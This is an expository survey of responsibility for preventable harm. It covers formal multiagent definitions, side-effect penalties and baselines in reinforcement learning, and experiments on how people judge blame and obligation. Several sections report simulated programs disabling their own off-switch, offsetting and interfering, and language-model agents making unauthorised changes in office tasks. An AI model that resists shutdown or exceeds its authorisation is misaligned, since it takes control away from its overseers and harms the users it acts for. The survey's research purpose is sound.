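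When neither carer gives a dose, the day carer is second-order responsible for the lack of a cure, because giving the first dose would have allowed the night carer to guarantee the cure. The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. That group includes the night carer, who never had a real choice, so second-order responsibility seems to identify the right person.

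Jiang and Naumov prove that when a sequence of *n* agents breaks a rule it could have kept, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*. Some series of actions would have kept the rule. If everyone before the last agent follows that series, the last agent can keep the rule and is responsible if it is broken. The second-to-last agent, if everyone earlier has followed the series, can therefore guarantee that someone will be responsible for any violation. If no one is, the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible for that gap. The same reasoning works backwards to the first agent, one order at a time. Checking that orders up to *d* are enough is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete, so each additional order moves the problem up two levels in the complexity hierarchy.

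However, making sure that someone will be responsible is different from protecting the patient. If the night carer is unreliable, giving the first dose guarantees that someone will be responsible if the patient is not cured, but it will probably leave the patient at 2 instead of 6. A day carer who gives nothing for this reason seems to have chosen well, yet is still second-order responsible.

### Dividing control so that agents oversee one another

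Mohsen and Naumov consider how to give several agents the power to prevent a harm. In their example, three factories stand between three lakes, and each must dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If we define the harm as dead fish in Lake B, a factory could avoid responsibility by killing the fish in another lake. Mohsen and Naumov therefore count dead fish in any lake as the harm.

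The factories act in turn. If the first uses Lake A and the second uses Lake C, the third can only choose between A and C, and fish will die either way. The second factory sees to this harm, but nobody is counterfactually responsible for it. If one company controlled both the second and third factories, it could always put the three loads in different lakes, so the responsibility gap would close.

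A system has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if we can achieve *k*-oversight by redistributing control over the decisions, we can do it with just *k* agents. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable arrangement or shows that none exists.

The proof assigns each point in the process a safety level, with level 0 meaning that harm is inevitable. No action lowers the level by more than one, and at every decision there is an action that doesn't lower it. We then give one agent all the decisions at level 1, a second agent all the decisions at level 2, and so on up to level *k*. If the process starts at level *k* or higher, it can reach harm only if each agent takes an action that lowers the level. Each agent could have prevented the harm by refusing to take such an action.

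In the two-dose case, the process starts at level 2 if the harm is injury, because injury requires the day carer to give the first dose and the night carer to withhold the second. If the harm is the lack of a cure, it starts at level 1, because giving nothing makes that harm inevitable at once. We can therefore have at most one responsible agent for every missed cure, and only if a single carer is in charge of both doses. Dividing the treatment between two carers adds a safeguard against injury, but it can leave no one responsible for a missed cure.

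Mohsen and Naumov are trying to create exactly what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion. They have in mind teams of unreliable AI agents, where two-oversight means that no single rogue agent can cause the harm. Whether this also works for people depends on whether each person becomes less careful because someone else could step in.

### Avoiding responsibility in advance

An agent choosing a plan often doesn't know what the others will do. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, suggest that such an agent should consider what it might turn out to be responsible for. They distinguish three kinds of responsibility:

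- *Active*: the agent's own actions guaranteed the outcome, which was otherwise avoidable.
- *Passive*: the agent could have prevented the outcome, given what the others actually did.
- *Contributive*: the agent belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, but would not have guaranteed it without that agent.

If three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, none of them is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible. Chockler and Halpern's definition would give each man a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

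A plan carries *anticipated* responsibility if there is some way the others might act that would make the agent responsible. Parker and colleagues prove that a group will reach a shared, achievable goal, even without communicating, if every member chooses a plan that carries no anticipated passive responsibility for missing it.

If the carers' goal is a cure, each carer's only safe plan is to give their dose, so they cure the patient. If their goal is to avoid injury, the day carer's only safe plan is to give nothing, and the patient ends at 6. Agents who worry only about responsibility for injuries will therefore never begin a treatment that could injure the patient if someone else failed to finish it.

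The theorem doesn't guarantee that safe plans exist. If the three dancers choose their costumes at the same time, any colour a dancer picks might match nobody when another colour would have matched someone. Every choice then carries anticipated passive responsibility, and the method can't help them coordinate.

### Sharing responsibility for a risk

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility when outcomes are uncertain. In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. Car 1 has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60 per cent chance. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash.

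To calculate each car's share, Mu and Najib imagine that some cars behave as they actually did while the others do their best to prevent the crash. The chance of a crash is 0.12 if both cars brake, 0.6 if only car 2 does, 0.2 if only car 1 does and 1 if neither does. They then use the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory that averages how much each agent adds to the risk across all possible orders of adding the agents. If we add car 1 first, its failure to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6. If we add it second, the risk rises from 0.2 to 1. Car 1's share is the average of these increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a share of 0.24. Car 1 has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

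Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these shares add up to a meaningful total, 0.88, the part of the risk the cars could have avoided together. Agents who contribute equally receive equal shares, and an agent who contributes nothing receives none.

If the carers give only the first dose, then under this method each is half responsible for the injury, and the night carer is fully responsible for the lack of a cure. If they give neither dose, the result depends on what the night carer would have done after a first dose. If the night carer would have given the second, the day carer is fully responsible for the lack of a cure. If not, each carer is half responsible for it. This closes the gap, but the night carer is then held responsible for a disposition that had no effect.

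Mu and Najib also show how to find stable combinations of strategies for agents who weigh their rewards against their share of responsibility. A car, for example, may accept more responsibility in return for a faster journey. This approach may be useful in designing machines, but it differs from the ordinary view that being responsible for a death gives someone a reason to have acted differently, however much time they saved.

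### What a preventing strategy leaves out

Jiang and Naumov present the principle of alternative possibilities as Frankfurt's definition of responsibility, although Frankfurt stated the principle in order to refute it. His objection applies to their definition too. If a standby intervener would have stopped the agent from doing anything else, the agent had no strategy for preventing the outcome, so under their definition the agent isn't responsible, whatever the agent's reasons for acting.

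Having a preventing strategy doesn't seem sufficient for blame either. Naumov describes how an uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. On Jiang and Naumov's definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision, because he could have prevented it by driving on. The lorry driver isn't responsible, because braking would not have prevented it. We could start the sequence earlier, when the lorry driver was deciding how closely to follow, but then the answer depends on where we start.

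Voting raises a different problem. Suppose three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No single vote could guarantee either outcome, yet all three voters seem responsible. Mohsen and Naumov discuss a "best-effort" definition, which holds each voter responsible for not doing what would most have helped to save the cat. They doubt that this definition has a clear meaning when agents act in turn.

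A test based only on strategies also leaves out what agents had reason to expect. If the carers give only the first dose, the day carer could have prevented the injury by giving nothing, whether the night carer was known to be careful or careless. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, this difference matters. If the day carer reasonably believes that the night carer is 99 per cent likely to finish, and no option is more burdensome than another, the day carer's blameworthiness for the injury is 0.01. If the night carer is certain to stop, it is 1. A day carer who gives nothing because the night carer is unreliable also receives little blame for the lack of a cure. Blameworthiness is 0.01 if the night carer has a 1 per cent chance of finishing, compared with 0.99 if the chance is 99 per cent.

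But this measure does not depend on what the day carer wants. A day carer who hates the patient and gives the first dose hoping that a reliable colleague will forget the second also has a blameworthiness of 0.01 for the injury. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if they would have had no reason to prefer their action had it made no difference to that outcome. The hostile carer intends the injury, even though it is unlikely, while a carer who hopes for a cure does not.

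## Simulated agents and the choice of reference state

Philosophers can argue about the right baseline after an injury has happened, but the designer of a learning program has to choose one before the program acts. In reinforcement learning, designers can usually specify the task they want to reward, such as carrying a box across a room, but not everything the program should leave alone on the way. If they reward only speed, the program will knock over a vase on the shortest path.

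One remedy is to penalise side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the program this total reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. It should be high enough to make a detour around the vase worthwhile, but low enough that a program asked for an omelette still breaks eggs. To calculate the penalty, the designer must also specify a baseline and a way of measuring distance from it.

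### Three baselines and two measures of distance

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the program began, which is also the point of comparison in the temporal account of harm. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the program had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline keeps everything the program did before its latest step and supposes that it did nothing at that step. So once the carer has given the first dose, the patient in the stepwise baseline has had one dose.

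The simplest measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This measure fails in the Box world, a small grid in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The program can push the box to one side, or take a shorter path that wedges the box in a corner permanently. Either push makes the starting arrangement unreachable, because the program ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the program takes the shorter one.

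Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead. The reachability of a state is γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the program needs to get there and γ is a number such as 0.99. States it can never reach count as 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

distance = average of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the actual state)

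Wedging the box rules out every arrangement with the box somewhere else, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box to one side. In the Box world, the simple measure scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1, on a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best performance.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea to *attainable utility preservation*. The program keeps track of how well it could do at a set of side tasks, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes those prospects:

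penalty = sum over side tasks of |best attainable score after the action − best attainable score after doing nothing|

The side tasks don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and in one grid world five such tasks were enough to prevent the side effect. A crate stuck in a corner makes many tasks harder, so a random sample will usually include some that it affects.

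Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because a program that disables its off-switch can do better at almost every side task than one that has shut down, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built two further grid worlds to test the baselines. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The program can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With a starting-state baseline, programs using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish and scored 0, because eating it would permanently change the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close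 to 1, because the person would also have eaten the dish if the program had done nothing.

In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the program earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the program took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. The vase breaks if the program never acts, so this baseline counted an intact vase as a deviation at every later step. The stepwise baseline removed the problem because it penalized the rescue only once, when the program earned the reward.

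Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five grid worlds. The program could trap a crate (Options), bump into a person (Damage), disable its own off-switch (Correction), rescue a vase and then put it back (Offset), or stop a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). The table shows whether each program avoided the unwanted behaviour. All the penalties count gains as well as losses, and "look-ahead" means simulating later steps.

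| Baseline | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise, no look-ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, with look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results are good evidence of what each rule leads a program to do, but they can't establish which rule is morally right, because the designers decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Turner and colleagues deducted 2 points for each side effect, and the program never observed the deduction. If the sushi were poisoned, knocking it off the belt would prevent harm, and the starting-state baseline would look like the best of the three.

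### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, because it can miss delayed harm. If a program drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, so a comparison at that step shows little harm. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the program had done nothing at the latest step, so the baseline also includes a broken vase and the comparison doesn't count the damage.

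The off-switch in Correction shows how large the error can be. The program shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only side task is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and each step of delay multiplies a point's value by 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the program could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is then 1, although the real difference between disabling the switch and leaving it alone is 250. The calculation assumes that the program will make the best use of its later options, much as possibilism does.

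Simulating continued inaction fixes this. In one simulation the program takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing throughout. The vase breaks or the program stays on in the first of these *inaction rollouts*, while the vase survives or the program shuts down in the second, so the penalty reflects the whole difference. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues used a weighted average over all later steps, so that effects that arrived after the simulation ended would still count.

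*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that rollouts don't fully solve the problem. It describes a program that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the program leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the program receives a penalty for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

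They therefore went back to the inaction baseline, measured from the beginning. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the program has a reason to close the door. This baseline brings back offsetting, but closing the door is a welcome form of it. Offsetting is a problem only when the program undoes an effect that was part of its task. For the vase on the belt, they suggest giving the reward for as long as the vase is intact, so that the program no longer gains by putting it back.

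In the same paper, they replaced the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do future tasks. This reward alone led the program to interfere, since a person who eats the sushi rules out every future task involving it. So they gave the program full credit for a task only if it could finish at least as quickly as a copy that had followed the baseline. If the program takes *n* steps and the copy takes *m*, the credit is γ raised to the larger of *n* and *m*. No course of action can then earn more credit than following the baseline, so the program provably has no incentive to interfere, at least in a world without chance.

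The program moved the sushi every time without this restriction and never with it. The restricted program also left no boxes stuck in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, while a program rewarded for being able to return to its starting state got both boxes stuck. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that approximated it could handle the puzzle, but left about one of the three boxes stuck on average.

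Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person entering the room knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The program should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others. To do this, it has to compare its actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator. Pitcovski and Peet would doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened.

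"Doing nothing" can also be a bad default. If a program is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The car is then wrecked in the stepwise baseline, so the program is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. The 2018 paper suggests "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but someone has to choose it for each task, just as someone has to choose the default actions in causal models of harm.

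### The two doses under each baseline

To apply these rules to the two-dose case, suppose the carer is a program. It earns no reward for the treatment itself, and its penalty is the patient's loss of well-being, not of options, compared with the baseline. Suppose also that the injury from the first dose takes a day to appear. The starting-state and inaction columns show penalties based on final results, and the stepwise columns show the sum of the penalties for the two steps.

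| Course of action | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise | Stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| No dose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First dose only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Only the starting-state baseline favors curing the patient over no treatment. Halting the illness is interference because the program did not cause the decline, but here we want it to interfere. The inaction baseline ranks the cure and no treatment equally, though the program will finish a treatment it has started. The plain stepwise baseline doesn't discourage any course of action, because the injury isn't visible after the first step and is already part of the baseline at the second.

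With rollouts, the program does best by giving neither dose. The first dose adds a penalty of 4 even if the second follows, because the rollout always assumes that the program will do nothing more. After the first dose, giving the second and stopping both add 0, so the program has no incentive to prevent the injury that the first dose will otherwise cause. The same problem arises in the open-door example, and moral philosophers call it letting oneself do harm.

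Penalising gains as well as losses makes the cure less attractive under every baseline except the plain stepwise one, where the result depends on how soon the cure becomes apparent. Measured from the starting state, curing the patient and leaving them untreated both carry a penalty of 2. With the inaction baseline, the cure and the abandoned treatment both carry a penalty of 4. With rollouts, the second dose adds a penalty of 8, so a program that has given the first dose does better to stop. Penalising gains makes a program accept shutdown, but it also makes the program reluctant to help. A large enough reward for curing the patient would outweigh any of these penalties, but then the designer's choice of reward determines whether the program cures the patient.

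### Work since 2025

More recent experiments confirm that a penalty for side effects can stop a program from intervening to prevent harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The program earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 0.01 points per step. It earns nothing for rescuing anyone or for leaving the vats intact.

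| Reward | Rescues, vat in the way | Rescues, vat off to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 98.7% | 0% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 0.3% | 0% |
| Task, penalty and effect on the other person | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Without a penalty, the program freed the person only when the vat blocked its path. A penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline stopped it from smashing the vat even then. Tong and colleagues kept the baseline and added a term for how each action changes the trapped person's prospects. The program estimates those prospects from its own experience of getting stuck in vats. With all three terms, it rescued the person almost every time and left the vat intact in 99.2 per cent of cases when nobody was inside.

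The new term counts gains as well as losses, but treats gains as benefits rather than further penalties. If we combined such a term with rollouts in the two-dose case, the first dose would score −4 and the second +8. The total of +4 is the patient's advantage over no treatment, because the intermediate level of 2 cancels out. The program would then start and finish the treatment. But someone still has to decide how much a rescue should weigh against a broken vat, because the experiment can't determine that.

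Other researchers have reused the older methods in new settings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an attainable-utility penalty as one of several weighted objectives in a proof about agents that tell the truth and accept shutdown. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns grid worlds into text tasks for language models. In its version of the side-effects test, an agent migrating a database can overwrite the schema in one step, which earns 2 visible points for speed but incurs a hidden penalty of 10 for losing data. The designers set that penalty by hand, so they need no baseline to calculate it.

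For language models that use office software, a list of the changes the user has authorised can replace the baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified the authorised changes. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one task, the user asks for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to go to a colleague, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. A model that picks one without asking acts without authority, even if it guesses correctly. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

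This test measures whether the model stayed within its permissions, not whether anyone was worse off. A carer with permission to give both doses who gives only one has done nothing unauthorised, so the test would record a failed task and no damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) instead compares all the records before and after a run. On its main task, this comparison found 20 cases of damage, 18 of which the standard check had scored as successes because it covered only the field named in the goal. Comparing with the starting state works well here as long as only the agent changes the records.

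The inaction baseline has also become a standard for judging results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an agent's performance detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened with no agent. Like Carlson, they reject the best possible result as the baseline, because an agent can fall short of it and still do good.

To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, they add a second reference value, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. This value is usually far below the inaction baseline, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. The closer an agent's results come to it, the more catastrophic they are. If this value were 0 for the patient, the single dose would take the patient two-thirds of the way there from the untreated level of 6.

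## Experiments on how people judge preventable harm

Designers of simulated worlds decide in advance what counts as a failure, and philosophers who argue from cases mostly rely on their own reactions. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether larger groups share some of those reactions. Most of these experiments measure judgments of responsibility, blame or obligation rather than harm itself, so they provide more evidence about the accounts of responsibility than about the choice of baseline.

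### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether people excuse someone who had no alternative. In their story, Bill learns that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers then seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, which he does. In some versions Bill had already decided to kill Frank and shoots him willingly, while in others he had forgiven Frank and is horrified.

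The pressure on Bill also varied between versions. He either had some chance of resisting, faced eight armed men who threatened to kill him and eleven others, or received a drug that made him unable to disobey. Seventy-two philosophy students took part in an experiment without the drug, and 48 took part in another that included it. Each student read one version and rated Bill's responsibility for the death from 1 to 7. A separate group of 48 students read versions that left out Bill's wishes and rated how free he was to do otherwise.

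| Pressure on Bill | Responsibility if willing | Responsibility if unwilling | Freedom to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some chance of resisting | 5.49 | 4.38 | 5.21 |
| Outnumbered by gunmen | 4.81 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Drugged | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.98 |

Both the pressure and Bill's attitude made a difference. Woolfolk and colleagues connect this with Frankfurt's view that people are responsible for acts they "identify" with, or roughly, embrace. But even the willing Bill scored below the midpoint of the scale when drugged. Only about eight students read each version in the drug experiment, and some may have been blaming the willing Bill for deciding to kill Frank before the hijacking. The drug also moves Bill's hand, whereas Black, the standby intervener in Frankfurt's example, never does anything.

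In *Frankfurt and the folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) used cases closer to Frankfurt's own. In two studies, participants judged agents responsible, blameworthy and at fault for bad actions and bad consequences, even though the agents lacked the alternatives that two popular principles require. These results fit van Inwagen's prevention principles less well than Fischer and Ravizza's verdict that Sam is responsible for the mayor's death.

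### Obligations that nobody can meet

Requiring an alternative seemed more plausible for wrongness than for blame, because "ought" is supposed to imply "can". In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), Chituc, Henne and colleagues tested whether people follow this principle. In their scenario, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11.45. Either way, he can no longer arrive on time.

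Participants read both versions and said whether, at 11.45, it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Sixty-eight per cent disagreed when the car had broken down, and 60 per cent agreed when Adams had stayed at home. In a follow-up experiment, judgments about what an agent ought to do correlated with judgments of blame, but not with judgments about what the agent could do. The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) reports that there were 79 participants, and quotes Chituc as saying that angry professors flooded the team with emails.

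In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) had drawn the stronger conclusion, from eight experiments, that people judge obligations without considering ability at all. In one of their stories, Walter promises to pick up a friend from the airport but has a serious car accident. Eighty per cent of participants chose the statement that he was obligated to pick up his friend but physically unable to do so.

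But this result depends heavily on the wording. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) gave 123 people the same story with three versions of the options.

| Wording of the options | Obligated | Not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| "Obligated, but not able" or "not obligated, and not able" | 88% | 12% |
| The same, with inability mentioned first | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| "Obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 5% | 88% |

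People who chose the original wording seem to have been summarising the story, in which Walter acquires an obligation and then loses the ability to fulfil it. When Kurthy and colleagues asked 31 of them what they had meant, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. With a clearer question, 126 of 127 people said that he was no longer obligated. The words "because" and "even if" might have influenced their answers, but in a similar story about a paralysed playground worker, 84 per cent gave the same answer when the question didn't include those words.

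This is convincing about Walter, but it doesn't overturn the result about Adams. Walter isn't to blame for his accident, and most participants also released Adams from his promise when his car broke down. It remains open whether people who make themselves unable to do something still ought to do it. Suppose one carer pours away the second dose to avoid the trouble of giving it, and another carer's dose is stolen. If people judge them as they judged Adams, many will say that only the first carer still ought to give the dose, although neither patient can now be cured. Blame would then affect judgments of obligation much as Hanna says it affects judgments of harm.

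We could also read "Adams ought to meet Brown" as a complaint that he should have left earlier. Cohen (2018), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, supports explanations of the experimental results that make the principle that "ought" implies "can" both intuitive and true. Turri (2017), in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, proposes that "ought" both describes people's responsibilities and encourages them to meet those responsibilities, and that ability limits only the encouragement. This would explain why each side can find a question that produces the answer it expects. The dispute between actualists and possibilists needs a different experiment, because Adams and Walter can't keep their promises, whereas the carer who stops after one dose could finish the treatment but won't.

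### Earlier and later steps

When several events lead to a bad outcome, people sometimes pick the first as the cause and sometimes the last. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, suggests that both patterns arise because people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Four experiments with college students supported this explanation.

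If the night carer finishes 99 per cent of treatments, the day carer's first dose raises the probability of injury from 0 to 0.01, and withholding the second dose raises it from 0.01 to 1. On this idea, nearly all the causal responsibility falls on the night carer. If the night carer never finishes a treatment, the first dose raises the probability to 1 and withholding the second adds nothing, so all of it falls on the day carer. This seems right about the day carer but wrong about the night carer, who could still have prevented the injury and whose bad reputation shouldn't be an excuse.

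Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, studied cases in which earlier agents have already settled the result. They asked 41 people to judge 32 imaginary teams of three athletes, who performed in turn and could each score up to 10 points. A team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics. If the first two athletes scored 1 point each, the team had failed before the third began.

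When all three athletes had the same score and the team had already failed, the third received about 2 points less blame than the others, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the third could still have changed the result, all three received about equal blame. Credit for winning followed a similar pattern. Even after the result was certain, though, the third athlete received more blame for a low score than for a high one.

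A further experiment with 78 people was identical except that the athletes didn't know each other's scores. The reduction in blame for equal scores disappeared. People therefore seem to excuse a late contributor only if that person knows that effort is pointless. If the day carer gives nothing, a night carer who knows this should get less blame for the missing cure. A night carer who skips the ward round without checking should not get less blame, although neither night carer could have cured the patient. Jiang and Naumov's definition treats these two night carers alike.

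Gerstenberg and Lagnado also describe an experiment by David Mandel that resembles Batman's heart attack. A victim who has been poisoned and is almost certain to die is killed in a car crash, and people name the crash as the cause of death. This result is a problem for Spellman's proposal, because the crash hardly changed the probability of death. It also supports the view that a cause which preempts another still counts as a cause, as Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm requires. However, naming a cause is not the same as judging that it did harm.

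### How close an agent came to making a difference

Chockler and Halpern measure an agent's degree of responsibility by how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) tested this measure in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* with 40 people recruited online, who judged contestants in a game of clicking on a moving dot. Some teams needed only one player to succeed, others needed every player to succeed, and some combined the two rules.

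In one comparison, the player's own success was always necessary for the team to win, but the number of teammates who failed varied. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the player's responsibility for the loss at 48 on average when two teammates would have had to do better before the player could make a difference, 58 when one would have had to, and 82 or more when the result already depended on the player. Chockler and Halpern's definition predicts this order.

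Another comparison contradicts their definition. When all four members of a team fail and one success would have been enough, each player could have won the game alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, a player's success would have changed the result only if the other three had also succeeded, so each player's degree is 1/4. Yet participants held players more responsible when everyone's success was necessary.

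Lagnado and colleagues explain this by adding "criticality", which is how important someone's contribution appears before anyone acts. A player whose success is necessary is fully critical, while four players who could each win the game alone share the criticality. A model that combined criticality with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility correlated at 0.90 with participants' judgments, compared with 0.77 for the degrees alone.

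If neither carer gives a dose, nobody is responsible for the missing cure under Jiang and Naumov's basic definition. But both carers are critical because the cure needs both doses, so these results suggest that people would hold at least one of them responsible. People would probably put most of the blame on the day carer, since the night carer can't act without the first dose and may know that it is missing. This matches what second-order responsibility implies, although people may reach it in a simpler way.

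People also don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In an earlier experiment that Lagnado and colleagues describe, a team needed successes from players C and D and from at least one of A and B. People blamed A less when only B succeeded than when only C succeeded. Three players failed in both cases, but B's success made A's unnecessary. This is evidence that people don't apply the "share-of-the-total" view that Parfit rejects.

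More recent models also include what an action reveals about the person who took it. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) studied votes in political committees in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*. In their model, people infer something about a voter's character and separately judge how much the vote contributed to the outcome. In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) report three experiments in which the credit for an unexpected action depended on whether the action suggested good or bad future performance.

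Intentions matter in a similar way. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2023), in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, showed people animated characters who helped or hindered one another. Participants' judgments of responsibility reflected both what would otherwise have happened and what the characters seemed to intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns very little blameworthiness to the day carer who hopes for an unlikely injury. People would probably judge that carer more harshly, because they seem to combine intention and causal contribution in a single judgment.

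### Failing to act

Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for a tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions. This tendency fits the doctrine of doing and allowing, but the number of people involved could also explain it. Someone who pushes a boulder is usually the only person doing so, whereas many people may fail to stop one that is already rolling.

Lagnado and colleagues discuss the bystander effect, in which people feel less responsible for helping a victim when others could also help. If one helper would have been enough, each bystander could have prevented the harm, so Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there are. Criticality explains why a lone bystander feels more responsible, because they know the victim's rescue depends on them. Testing the doctrine itself would require comparing acts and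 omissions that are equally critical. Rachels's example of Smith and Jones comes close, since each man is the only person who could have saved the child.

Criticality may also help explain why we single out the carer rather than the visitor to the ward. Both could have given the second dose, but everyone was relying on the carer.

### What people want done afterwards

The carer who has given one dose can still repair the injury. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked what people value in a repair. In their stories, an AI agent has already caused harm while using a computer, for example by installing an update that turns out to be malicious. The agent could then disconnect the machine, restore a backup, or erase everything and check the rest of the network.

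A total of 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of recovery plans. They rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's choices, and then chose the better plan. Overall, they favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. They gave more weight to communication and the user's choices in stories about mental health support, and to speed in stories about urban traffic.

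This fits poorly with a rule that measures a repair only by how closely the final state matches a baseline. Two plans can restore the same files but differ in how long the user waits and whether anyone explains what went wrong. In the two-dose case, people might prefer an antidote that works at once to a second dose that takes months, even though the second dose leaves the patient better off. But the study doesn't test Unruh's claim that we have special obligations to those we have wrongly endangered, because participants chose between plans rather than saying what the agent owed anyone.

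They also disagreed a good deal. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this to reflect real differences in values. It could also mean that the plans were hard to tell apart and people were guessing, since either would produce low agreement.

### Whether majority judgments are evidence

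Whether such findings should change a moral view depends partly on what the view is about. In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) use the result about Adams against a claim about meaning, that "ought" implies "can" by definition. If it did, they argue, competent speakers would reject "he ought to but can't" just as they reject "Pat is a bachelor but not male". Philosophers could reply that they mean a more refined concept, but Henne and colleagues answer that these philosophers would then have to defend that concept and show why it matters to everyone else.

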